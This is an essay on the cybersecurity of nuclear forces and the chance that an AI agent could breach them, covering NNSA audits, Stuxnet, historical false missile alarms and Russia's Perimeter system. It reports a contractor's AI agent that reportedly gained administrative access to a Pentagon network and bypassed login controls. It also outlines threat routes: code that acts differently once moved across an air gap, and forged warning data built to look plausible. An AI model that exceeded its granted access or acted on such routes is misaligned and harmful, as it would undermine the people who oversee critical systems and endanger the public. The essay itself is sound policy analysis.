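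An intruder in an office network might find staff lists, contracts, delivery schedules, passwords and maps of other networks. Ordinary commercial security protects these networks, and secrets are supposed to be kept on separate ones. That separation gives only partial protection. According to IBTimes UK, former National Security Agency hacker Jake Williams pointed out that unclassified details can reveal classified information when combined.

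The US Air Force's Cloud One platform, which runs scores of applications on four commercial cloud companies' services, has the same problem on a larger scale. In November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had breached the platform and that the Air Force had discovered this only in the previous month or so, during upgrade work (Global News, *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*). A source told the Associated Press (2026) that the intrusion dated to early 2026. If both accounts are right, the hackers went unnoticed for more than half a year. Neither report attributes the breach to AI.

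The anonymous sources disagree about how serious the intrusion was. The Associated Press's source called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems, while one of Reuters' sources called a breach of Cloud One "a big deal". Reuters couldn't establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took anything. Cloud One's applications include one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations and another that combines air-defence radar data from across North America. One source said that the intruders had reached the layer from which administrators manage the platform. This could in theory have let them check the status of military aircraft, though nobody has shown that they did.

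In response, the Air Force blocked updates to applications on Cloud One, so its staff could not fix a new batch of serious software flaws that had just become public. An intrusion can therefore make a network less secure even if the intruder takes nothing.

Outsiders forced their way in during both breaches, but the contractor gave its AI agent access to NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, received login details so that it could write software and create cloud servers. With them, it gained administrative access and bypassed the normal login controls. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which held information that is unclassified but still restricted by law.

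TechRadar's *It's 100 percent a national security threat* treats the leak of passwords as confirmed, but the other accounts of WIRED's report do not. Accenture rejects the allegations and says investigators cleared it, but it has not named the investigators or made clear whether it denies that the agent was ever connected. If WIRED's sources are right, the agent ran for two months on a network whose own staff were barred from using Claude, which suggests that nobody was enforcing the ban by checking what was running.

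### Laboratories and factories

Contractors run the eight laboratory and production sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and the computers there fall into three groups. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examines all three. The first is ordinary computing, which includes the supercomputers the laboratories use to design and assess warheads. The second is "operational technology", which means the machines that make and test parts, and the controls for the buildings that house them. The third is the electronics inside the weapons or in contact with them.

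An intruder in the computers used to design warheads could steal the designs or alter the models that scientists use in place of explosive tests. In the factories, the test equipment may be the most attractive target. The sites have thousands of testing devices, many built for a single purpose, and their data help certify that weapons work. Someone who altered the data could get a bad part accepted or a good one rejected. This would not set off a weapon, but a government that discovered the change might be unable to trust part of its arsenal until engineers had rechecked it.

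GAO looked for six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for security and monitoring risks continuously. NNSA had fully adopted four of them in ordinary computing, and its contractors three. In the factories, NNSA had fully adopted none. It had done most of what GAO wanted for the electronics in weapons, but had no strategy for the threats specific to those electronics.

Nuclear weapons sites are hard to secure partly because they have so much equipment. GAO's follow-up report, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), states that NNSA thought it might have hundreds of thousands of operational systems, about 46,000 of them at Kansas City. As of May 2023, only the Nevada site had broken down its most important capability into its component systems, assessed the risks and identified remedies. Most sites had picked one system or component to learn on, and an assessment could take up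 to a year. At that pace, working through the systems one at a time is too slow to secure them all. NNSA also found that it lacked realistic models of how someone might attack its weapons through their electronics, and was developing one.

By October 2025 GAO had closed all nine of its 2022 recommendations to NNSA as implemented. NNSA had written a strategy for the electronics in weapons, reissued its main security directive and made a formal case for the money needed to protect its factories. Most of these are documents, though, and making the case for money does not itself protect the factories. The SharePoint breach came ten months after the new directive, but the damage seems to have been small and the flaw was new, so the breach is not enough to conclude that the directive failed.

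A later audit of the whole Energy Department by the accounting firm KPMG identified eight areas for improvement, including how the department puts its data strategy into practice (Edwards, 2026, *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program*).

### Suppliers and maintenance

NNSA's contractors depend on thousands of subcontractors, which supply computers, factory machines and sometimes parts that go into the weapons. In 2022 three of the seven main contractors told GAO they did not think their contracts required them to oversee subcontractors' security. NNSA has since told them they must, and now includes this oversight in their annual evaluations.

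In May 2021 criminals attacked Sol Oriens, a small research company working for one of NNSA's contractors. They published invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects, according to media reports that GAO cites. The company said it had no indication that the incident involved classified information. A supplier like this is much easier to attack than a weapons laboratory, and the laboratory lets the supplier's deliveries through its defences.

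An attacker who breaches a software supplier can reach many of its customers at once. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many federal agencies used to manage their networks, and through it reached several of those agencies, including the Energy Department. The department said in December 2020 that the malicious software had reached only its business networks and had not affected the national security work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

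Maintenance also gives people access. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems, according to ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, were supposed to supervise the engineers but often knew far less about the technology. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Soon after the report appeared, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. People who approve the work of an AI agent that programs better than they do have much the same difficulty supervising it.

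Some known weaknesses remain because too few people are available to fix them. The Pentagon's inspector general examined five Air Force installations that the military counts as critical infrastructure, and all five lacked staff with enough cybersecurity expertise. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Says Air Force Improved Cybersecurity at Critical Sites* also reports that nobody had told most owners of the control systems about flaws they could have fixed. The audit was not specifically about nuclear bases, but they need the same scarce specialists.

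### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best evidence that an attacker can reach and damage an isolated nuclear plant. The plant had thousands of centrifuges, which enrich uranium gas by spinning it at very high speed. Iran kept them in underground halls protected by guards and air defences, and the computers that controlled them had no internet connection.

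The attackers relied on people to carry the program across the air gap. The security company Symantec traced the main versions to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The program could travel on removable drives, and a contractor could have unknowingly brought it into the plant on a drive or laptop. The journalists Huib Modderkolk and Kim Zetter reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had also helped to get an early version inside.

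Stuxnet spread widely but did physical damage only where it found an arrangement of industrial equipment that matched the one at Natanz. An early version interfered with the valves that protected the centrifuges. Later versions changed the speed of the rotors, which wore them out or broke them. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable, so engineers who saw them failing had no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

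David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, noticed that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought the Stuxnet malware was a plausible cause. In November 2010 Iran's president admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together, but neither government has acknowledged it.

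It is less clear how much this delayed Iran. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive and that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had continued to grow. The attack was plainly a technical success, but it may have done little to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The attackers also lost control of where the program spread. A Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010, and by that September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. It did little harm on those machines because its makers had carefully limited what it could do. A less careful attacker, or an AI agent with a loosely worded goal, might not set such limits.

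Stuxnet took years of work and detailed knowledge of the plant, and its makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. An AI agent acting alone would find it hard to obtain a hall of centrifuges for such tests. But once Stuxnet was inside the plant, it needed no contact with its makers. It was about half a megabyte, whereas the most capable AI models with downloadable weights run to hundreds of gigabytes. An agent outside an isolated network would therefore not have to get its own model in. A small program with fixed instructions might be enough, provided the agent knew what the program would find there.

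### Missiles, bombers and submarines

An attacker who got into the computers of a missile or bomber could learn how the weapon performs, keep it from working when needed, or give its owner reason to distrust it. Firing it would be far harder because of the launch codes and the crews. These weapons are also out of reach of public networks most of the time. A submarine on patrol, for example, receives short messages and sends almost nothing. The best opportunities for an attack come while companies are writing the software or when technicians connect test equipment for maintenance.

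In 2018 GAO published its first broad review of cybersecurity in weapon systems. It covered weapons in development and was not specifically about nuclear ones. According to HSToday, Pentagon testers playing attackers had taken control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly gone unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Officials in charge of the weapons believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because some programmes had not been tested at all. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) notes that the Pentagon had only recently made the problem a priority, after decades of warnings.

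Eight years later, testing still tends to come late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Compared with a year earlier, fewer of the largest programmes had completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestone. Of 19 programmes on a faster track for prototypes, only four had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before moving on. Several others intended to test later than the guidance advised, when flaws are harder to fix.

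GAO's pages on individual nuclear programmes are more informative than the totals:

| Programme | What it will do | Cybersecurity position in GAO's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Replace the Minuteman III land-based missile | No approved cybersecurity strategy; about 18% of the software written |
| Long Range Standoff | Replace the air-launched nuclear cruise missile | Some tests delayed; final assessment due in September 2027 |
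| B-52 radar | Equip 76 bombers for nuclear and conventional missions | Two key tests planned for after production starts |

Sentinel will not enter service until the early 2030s, so none of this means that an intruder could take over an American missile today. Its managers say that the missile's security requirements are maturing, and they plan to update the security strategy when full development resumes, which they hope will be in December 2026. But the Air Force expects to keep such weapons for decades, and a weakness built in now could last as long. Staff cuts may make such a weakness harder to find. Of the 48 programmes that GAO questioned about their workforce, 37 had lost military, civilian or contract staff.

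The Pentagon wants its networks to follow "zero trust", the principle that no user or device should have access merely because it is already inside the network. Most weapon programmes have no strategy for this. Some told GAO that they didn't need one because their system had no network connection. However, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet.

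### Nuclear command and control

An intruder in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could do the most harm by falsifying a warning or cutting a leader's contact with the forces. NC3 also has the strongest defences. Much of the equipment is old and isolated, several systems can do the same job, and people check messages at each stage. Until 2019, one of the networks that carry American nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Few outsiders would have known how to attack it, and those who did would have had no way to connect to it.

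The US is replacing that equipment. According to GAO, it is modernising virtually all its nuclear weapons capabilities, most of which date from the Cold War. In April 2026 Gebara (2026), the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear policy, told a House committee that the work extended from the delivery vehicles to the command and communications systems. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate that sustaining and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The programme includes new missile-warning satellites, hardened communications satellites and a flying command post.

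The new systems will probably have more connections as well as newer parts. Pentagon officials have discussed integrating nuclear command systems with conventional ones, and the Pentagon has looked to commercial technology for future improvements. A link to a conventional network gives commanders another way to send messages in a war, but an intruder could also use it to get in from a network that far more people use.

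Congress requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack, and has since ordered it to base its defences on the threats that NC3 actually faces. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General began auditing what the Pentagon had done to reduce the risks to high-risk NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). No results appear to be public, and the most useful parts may never be. Outsiders can therefore describe the safeguards that NC3 should have, but they cannot tell how well those safeguards work.

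### How much protection does isolation give?

Sceptics have a good case that an AI agent is very unlikely to get into the core of a nuclear force. Old equipment runs little software, so it offers little to attack. Its designs are unusual and often secret, so an agent trained on public material may know nothing about them. If an intruder disabled one radio link, others would still work. The procedures also allow for machine failure by having trained people confirm the machines' output.

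NNSA officials told GAO in 2023 that older warheads contained little information technology that was at risk. This is partly luck, because the designers gave little thought to hackers but worked when computers were primitive. GAO gives the B61-12 bomb's control unit as an example of the electronics that now need protection, and the warheads due after 2030 may contain more of them.

Modernisation weakens the sceptics' argument but doesn't refute it. New equipment can encrypt its messages and record attempts to tamper with it, which much old equipment can't, so replacing a 1970s computer may well improve security. But new equipment also comes with a lot of software, and more code generally means more flaws. Sentinel's managers rate its software as high risk, partly because more of the code needs nuclear certification than they had projected. When US agencies tried Anthropic's Mythos model on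 highly secure government systems, it reportedly found flaws within hours.

Modernisation also affects redundancy, and some simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose an intruder must defeat $n$ separate defences, and let $p_i$ be the chance of defeating defence $i$ when each has to be attacked separately. Let $c$ be the chance that one shared weakness, such as a flaw in software that all of them use, defeats everything at once. The intruder's overall chance of success is

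$$P = c + (1-c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of defeating each of three defences. If they share no weakness, the chance $P$ that it defeats all three is 0.1%. If there is a 2% chance $c$ that a shared weakness defeats them all at once, $P$ rises to about 2.1%, roughly twenty times as much. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the government could supply real ones, but they suggest that counting backup systems is of little use without knowing what they have in common. Old systems that different companies built in different decades probably have less in common than new ones that use the same commercial software.

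Isolation also depends on the people who carry updates and data across the air gap. Any of them might be dishonest or careless, or might not understand what they are carrying. If WIRED's account is accurate, the contractor on NIPRNet meant no harm and wanted help with programming.

The most plausible route for an AI attack seems to be code that people move from unclassified networks to classified ones. The Vanguard USA, citing WIRED, notes that the military often tests tools on NIPRNet before moving them to its isolated networks. Williams warned that code could behave normally on the unclassified network and do something malicious on the classified one. There is no evidence that this happened in the Accenture case, but the agent there was writing code and adding it to a Pentagon system, apparently without the knowledge of anyone in charge of the network. If any of that code had later moved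 to a classified network, it would have crossed the air gap through an authorised transfer.

Reviewers should catch harmful code before a transfer, but it is hard to estimate how often they would, especially as AI agents write more of the code and people read less of it. Operators can also install equipment that lets data travel in only one direction, although this doesn't help if the incoming data is itself harmful.

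Sceptics are probably right that an AI agent could not launch a missile from the internet. The broader claim that an agent could do nothing significant to a nuclear force is weaker. Office networks and suppliers are already exposed, and the factories have too many machines to check quickly. An intruder might also do harm by altering a design file or a test result, without reaching the launch system.

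### Countries that publish too little to judge

Nobody can make a similar assessment of Russia, China, North Korea, Pakistan, India or Israel from public sources. None of these countries publishes audits of its nuclear command systems comparable to the American ones, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Britain and France release more about their budgets and policies, but little about how well the computers in their nuclear systems would resist an intruder.

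Civil nuclear programmes are sometimes more open about their security failings. In 2024 a British court fined the company that runs Sellafield, a large nuclear waste and reprocessing site, £332,500 for years of poor cybersecurity. The regulator had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. In India, officials at the Kudankulam nuclear power plant denied reports of a cyberattack in October 2019, saying that the plant's control systems were isolated. The next day the state company that owns the plant confirmed that it had found malicious software on a computer in the administrative network. The control systems seem to have been unaffected, so the officials may have been right about them, but the public could not tell that from the first denial.

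Secrecy makes it hard to judge how exposed the other nuclear forces are. Russia may have kept more old equipment with few connections, which would make it hard to reach, or it may have neglected to fix that equipment. China is building many new missiles and warning systems, which could be either better protected or more connected. The American audits make the United States look worse than countries that publish nothing, but they also forced NNSA to write a strategy for protecting the electronics in its warheads.

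## How could false data or lost contact lead to nuclear use?

An intruder in a nuclear force's systems could contribute to nuclear use by sending a launch order, making leaders believe that an attack was under way, or cutting the links between leaders and their forces. Nobody has publicly documented an intruder doing any of these, so the evidence comes from faults and mistakes: American false alarms in 1980, a Soviet one in 1983, the loss of contact with 50 American missiles in 2010, and a false intelligence report in 2026. These incidents are useful evidence because an officer looking at a false display faces much the same decision whether a broken chip or an AI agent caused it.

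### Taking direct control of a launch

An intruder trying to launch an American land-based missile would have to get past the equipment's isolation, the secret codes and the launch crews. The skill needed to defeat one of these safeguards is little help against the others. For example, an AI agent that is very good at finding software flaws may still have no way to work out a code it has never seen.

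Crews don't provide this protection everywhere. Russia's Perimeter system is a backup for sending launch orders if the usual links fail. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that it includes missiles that would fly over the country transmitting the order. Surviving missiles in silos would then launch without their crews going through the usual procedures. A forged transmission would bypass those crews, but it would need the right codes, and no public evidence suggests an outsider could get them.

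Most analysts therefore worry more about the information that reaches leaders and the leaders' links to their forces. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a weapon. Podvig worries mainly about automating the assessment of early-warning data.

### A false warning

If an intruder altered the data from American warning satellites to show a false launch, ground radars should fail to confirm it, unless the intruder had altered their data too. If the intruder instead altered the messages that command centers send one another, officers could compare their displays with the sensors' readings or telephone NORAD, the warning command. If these checks did not expose the false alarm, senior officers would ask whether the apparent attack made sense, and the president could still decide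 to wait.

The false alarms of 1980 tested several of these checks. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centers a message giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero, partly to test the line. Then a 47-cent computer chip began putting 2s in the message. On his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Podvig reconstructs what happened from declassified documents.

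At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's screens, which received data by a different route, showed no attack, so NORAD gave the all-clear. But then Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's showed 200 missiles from submarines and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly landed already.

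According to a later Senate report, staff at every command post were by then convinced the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the conference to a level that can include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. NORAD then went back to the same computer set-up to try to reproduce the fault. Three days after the first alarm, the false missiles reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again.

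In a 1980 memo, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because the displays showed that no radar or satellite had detected a launch. Brown considered the computer problem serious but was confident that the United States would take no offensive action on false information.

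Podvig is less reassured. The officers had the sensor data and NORAD's assurance that nothing was happening, but they kept working through checklists that didn't allow for the display being wrong. He concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". Both men have a point. Nobody came close to launching a missile, but the officers took 32 minutes to close an incident that most of them already thought was an error, which is longer than the 30 minutes or so a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive.

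A false alarm had reached the White House seven months earlier, when data from an exercise appeared on NORAD's screens. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, an official woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to call the president when the warning turned out to be false. (The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places the call in June 1980 instead.)

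Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer wrongly classified signals from the Soviet Union's warning satellites as the launch of five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that received the data, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He apparently reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would launch more than five missiles.

The error came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) adds that the United States was openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe and that NATO was organising a military exercise.

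In an earlier post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig disputes the common view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He argues that at least three further levels of command would have assessed the alarm. If all of them had believed it, the General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which prepared the forces to retaliate. The Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage, and he accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

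People recognized both alarms as false partly because the attacks looked wrong. The 1980 displays jumped from two missiles to 200 and then to 2,020, and they differed between command centers. The attack shown in 1983 was absurdly small. A fault is as likely to produce a strange picture as a convincing one, but an agent that knew what officers expected to see might forge an attack of a plausible size and show the same numbers at every command center. The officers' good record with accidental alarms is therefore rather weak evidence that they would catch a deliberate one.

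Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who wrote the Senate report on the 1980 alarms, worried that an adversary might insert stray data to confuse the whole system. AI could help defenders. Agahi points out that software could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. This would probably work better for detecting broken equipment than for detecting an intruder who had studied normal readings.

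### How much do two alarms prove?

Checking satellite data against radar data helps only if no single cause can produce false data in both. An example with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose the chance of a real attack during a crisis is 1 in 1,000. A sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. In a million such crises, about 1,000 would involve a real attack, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 999 false alarms. An alarm from this sensor would therefore mean a real attack only about 50% of the time.

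If the sensors fail independently, two alarms are much stronger evidence of an attack than one. In a million occasions that include 1,000 real attacks, both sensors detect about 980 of the attacks but give a false alarm together only about once. When both give an alarm, the attack is therefore real about 99.9% of the time.

Next, add a 1 in 1,000 chance that an intruder has forged both alarms. This produces about 999 more false pairs of alarms, and the chance that two alarms mean a real attack falls back to about 50%. In general, if $p$ is the chance of an attack, $d$ the chance that a sensor detects it, $a$ the chance of a false alarm and $f$ the chance that an intruder has forged both alarms, then

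$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{two alarms}) = \frac{p\,d^2}{p\,d^2 + (1-p)\left[f + (1-f)\,a^2\right]}.$$

This calculation ignores forgeries during a real attack, which hardly change the answer. Two sensors help because $a^2$ is tiny, here one in a million. Once $f$ is much larger than that, most of the benefit disappears, and better sensors can't restore it. Even with perfect sensors ($d=1$ and $a=0$), the chance of a real attack would be about 50%.

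A check that the intruder can't reach is much more useful. Suppose a third sensor is as accurate as the others but sends its data over a separate network. If it also gives an alarm, the chance of a real attack goes back up to about 99.9%. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. People could make a similar check, for example by telephoning a radar station whose staff can see the radar's own output, as long as the intruder hasn't altered that output too.

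The real numbers are unknown, presidents don't decide by formula, and a real warning contains far more information than a yes or no. But alarms that turn out to be harmless are common. The Senate report counted 1,500 to 2,000 low-level missile conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, all prompted by real physical signals. Officers judged that fewer than 100 a year involved a possible threat to North America.

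### False intelligence before any alarm

An intruder could influence how leaders interpret an alarm without touching a sensor. The chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000 in a crisis but only 1 in 1 million in quiet times, when a single alarm would mean a real attack only about 0.1% of the time. False intelligence that persuaded leaders they were in a crisis would raise their estimate of the odds 1,000-fold, about as much as a false alarm from one sensor would.

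False intelligence apparently nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers in 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

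Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

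CNN based the story on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command responded to its questions. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes the event more cautiously, saying that flawed intelligence almost led the US to board the ship. Boarding it could have led to a serious clash, but nothing suggests that anyone considered using nuclear weapons.

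The standard format may have mattered as much as the chatbot's mistake, since commanders are used to trusting documents that use it. An intruder who could place a false report in the same system would benefit from the same trust. Close examination did expose the mistake, but only after the operation had begun. Such an examination might not happen at all elsewhere, because intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what its AI tools produce, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

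### True warnings that nobody believes

Leaders could also dismiss a real attack as a trick or a fault. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. Officers were already used to ignoring some false alarms. On 28 May, a few days before the main incident, displays at two command centers showed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles for about six seconds, and nobody convened a conference, which was the right decision. But NORAD said random computer and communication failures happened two or three times a year, and before June it had not recorded them.

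Suspicion of an intrusion could make this worse. In the illustrative calculation, $f$ is the leaders' estimate of the chance of forgery. If they learn that an agent has been in the warning network, $f$ rises whether or not the agent forged anything, and they have reason to doubt two genuine alarms. An intruder could therefore weaken a country's warning system just by letting its leaders discover the break-in.

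Disbelieving a true warning could deprive leaders of the chance to disperse bombers, move to safety or warn the public. An enemy who knew about the doubts could also be more tempted to strike first. Training officers to be more sceptical makes them less likely to believe a false warning but more likely to dismiss a true one. An independent source of evidence reduces both mistakes. After the 1980 alarms, the Pentagon moved NORAD to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It also kept voice lines open between the command centers so officers could quickly identify a false display.

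### When leaders lose contact with their forces

An intruder who wanted to cut leaders off from their forces would have to block the usual link and then the backups. People at each end would notice the silence, try other channels and look for the cause. They would then have to decide whether it was a fault or an attack.

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force, for about 45 minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the squadron's five launch control centers regularly send electronic queries to check each missile's condition, and these queries got out of sync and jammed the system. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who attributed the problem to one control center that "didn't wait to take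 its turn".

The Air Force immediately sent troops to inspect the missile sites, who found no damage or evidence of sabotage. Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, a type of part that had also failed at two other control centers in the late 1990s (Pessin, 2010, *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*).

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reports that officials stressed the missiles could not have launched by accident. The Air Force also said it had never lost the ability to launch them, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. John Noonan, a former missile officer, still considered the failure "a big deal". He told a panel reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 300 shifts he had seen a single missile lose contact perhaps three or four times. Losing contact also affects some of the security systems at the missiles'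 silos, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010).

The American system generally fails safely when a link breaks, because crews don't treat silence as an order to launch. The danger is in how leaders react. When 50 missiles stopped responding in 2010, the country was at peace and troops had time to check them. If the same thing happened during a crisis, perhaps alongside a satellite warning, the president might think that an attack had started and that the remaining forces would soon be out of reach too. The president could then feel pressure to launch while orders still got through, or to let commanders decide for themselves. Blaming the wrong country for the failure would add to the danger.

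Backup links, such as flying command posts, make this outcome less likely. But an intruder who managed to disable them all wouldn't have to keep them disabled for long if leaders believed they had only minutes to act.

### How launch on warning shortens the time for checking

These checks all take time, and launch on warning limits how much time leaders have. If leaders decided before the radar data arrived, they would be relying on the satellites alone. In the illustrative calculation, they would be acting on a 50% chance of a real attack, when waiting a few more minutes might lower that estimate to about 1% or raise it to 99.9%.

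The best argument for launch on warning is that an enemy can't expect to destroy missiles that will already have been launched. But submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so the United States could still retaliate if the president waited. If leaders waited until nuclear weapons had exploded, they would have evidence that an intruder would find very hard to fake, but they might lose many of their land-based missiles and perhaps their own lives.

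The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what was left, partly because its geography made launch on warning practically impossible, according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. In the 1980s it began working towards "launch under attack", which meant firing its surviving missiles while enemy missiles were still arriving. It would still have to detect real explosions first. The Soviet approach gave better protection against a false warning, but it meant someone had to be able to order retaliation if the leaders were dead.

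### Perimeter and automated retaliation

Russia's answer to this problem includes Perimeter, which people in the West often call the Dead Hand. In September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, published reports about a command bunker connected with the system. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) describes the bunker, Object 1335, which lies inside a mountain in the Urals.

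The evidence for the construction work is strong. Danwatch collected more than two million documents on Russian military purchases from a public database. The documents record thousands of orders for Object 1335 from 2018 onwards, including more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system*, the investigators also used satellite images and photographs posted by Russian military personnel.

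The evidence about what the bunker does is thinner and comes largely from articles by Russian officers, above all Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter and later worked on its upgrade. Khalin wrote that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky (2026) explains in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that an officer in a protected command post makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, leaders switch the system on in advance, and it can then retaliate without another human decision if certain conditions hold.

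Podvig says Russia never deactivated the system, so it could not have "reactivated" it. He accepts that the bunker had a major upgrade but sees no sign that its purpose changed. He also says that the automatic capability existed in the 1980s, although a Soviet document shows that the system did not operate that way. This is hard to reconcile with his 2006 statement, quoted by The Insider, that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The Insider also reports that Perimeter's designers considered an automatic version but abandoned it because they might not have been able to stop it. Podvig may have been distinguishing the Perimeter missiles from the wider command system, but public sources don't establish what either can do.

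Khalin had direct knowledge of the system, so his claim deserves some weight. But he may have wanted to make Russia's deterrent sound formidable, and having a capability is different from planning to use it. It seems very likely that Russia expanded the bunker and possible that the system has an automatic mode, but it is unproven that Russia would ever switch it on.

Russia's procedures still require a human decision, but they treat lost contact very differently from American procedures. According to The Insider, a command post can order retaliation without the supreme commander if three conditions hold: the supreme commander has authorised this option in advance, the system confirms that communications have failed, and it detects nuclear explosions on Russian territory. An intruder might be able to help bring about the first two. A false warning could persuade leaders to give the advance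 authorisation, and a broken link could look like the loss of the leadership. The third would be harder to fake, because the intruder would also have to falsify readings from the instruments that detect explosions.

An officer in the command post is another obstacle to a mistaken launch. In the 1970s, the command center of the Soviet missile forces sent a preliminary command by mistake. Podvig says that only one missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Automatic retaliation would remove the chance for an officer to catch such an error. Podvig questions how much this matters, since an officer who simply turns a key when a red light comes on is hardly better than a wire. That is true of a badly trained officer, but his example suggests that people often do more.

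States could still find automation attractive. It would guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed a country's leaders, and some American writers have called for the United States to build its own automated system. Automation might also make nuclear threats more believable. For *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed British members of parliament and the public about a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to help. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

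A survey about an imaginary crisis can't show how a government would behave in a real one, but it does reveal an incentive to automate threats, which are more believable when nobody can change their mind at the last moment. That also means nobody could stop the system if an intruder had supplied the data that set it off.

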